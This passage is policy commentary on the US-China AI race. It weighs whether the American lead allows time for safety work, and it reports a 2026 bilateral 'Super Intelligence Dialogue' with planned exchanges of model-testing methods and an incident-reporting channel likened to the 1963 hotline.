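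How much this dilemma matters depends on the size of the American lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western leadership, while the experts Qi quotes say China is closing the gap. With a two-year lead, the United States can spend a year on safety and still be ahead, but with a two-month lead it can get that year only through an agreement.

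The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November Bessent said that they expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and would set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also says that the two countries will go on competing.

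The incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. It is far less ambitious than the merger Good imagined, because each country is keeping its own machines.
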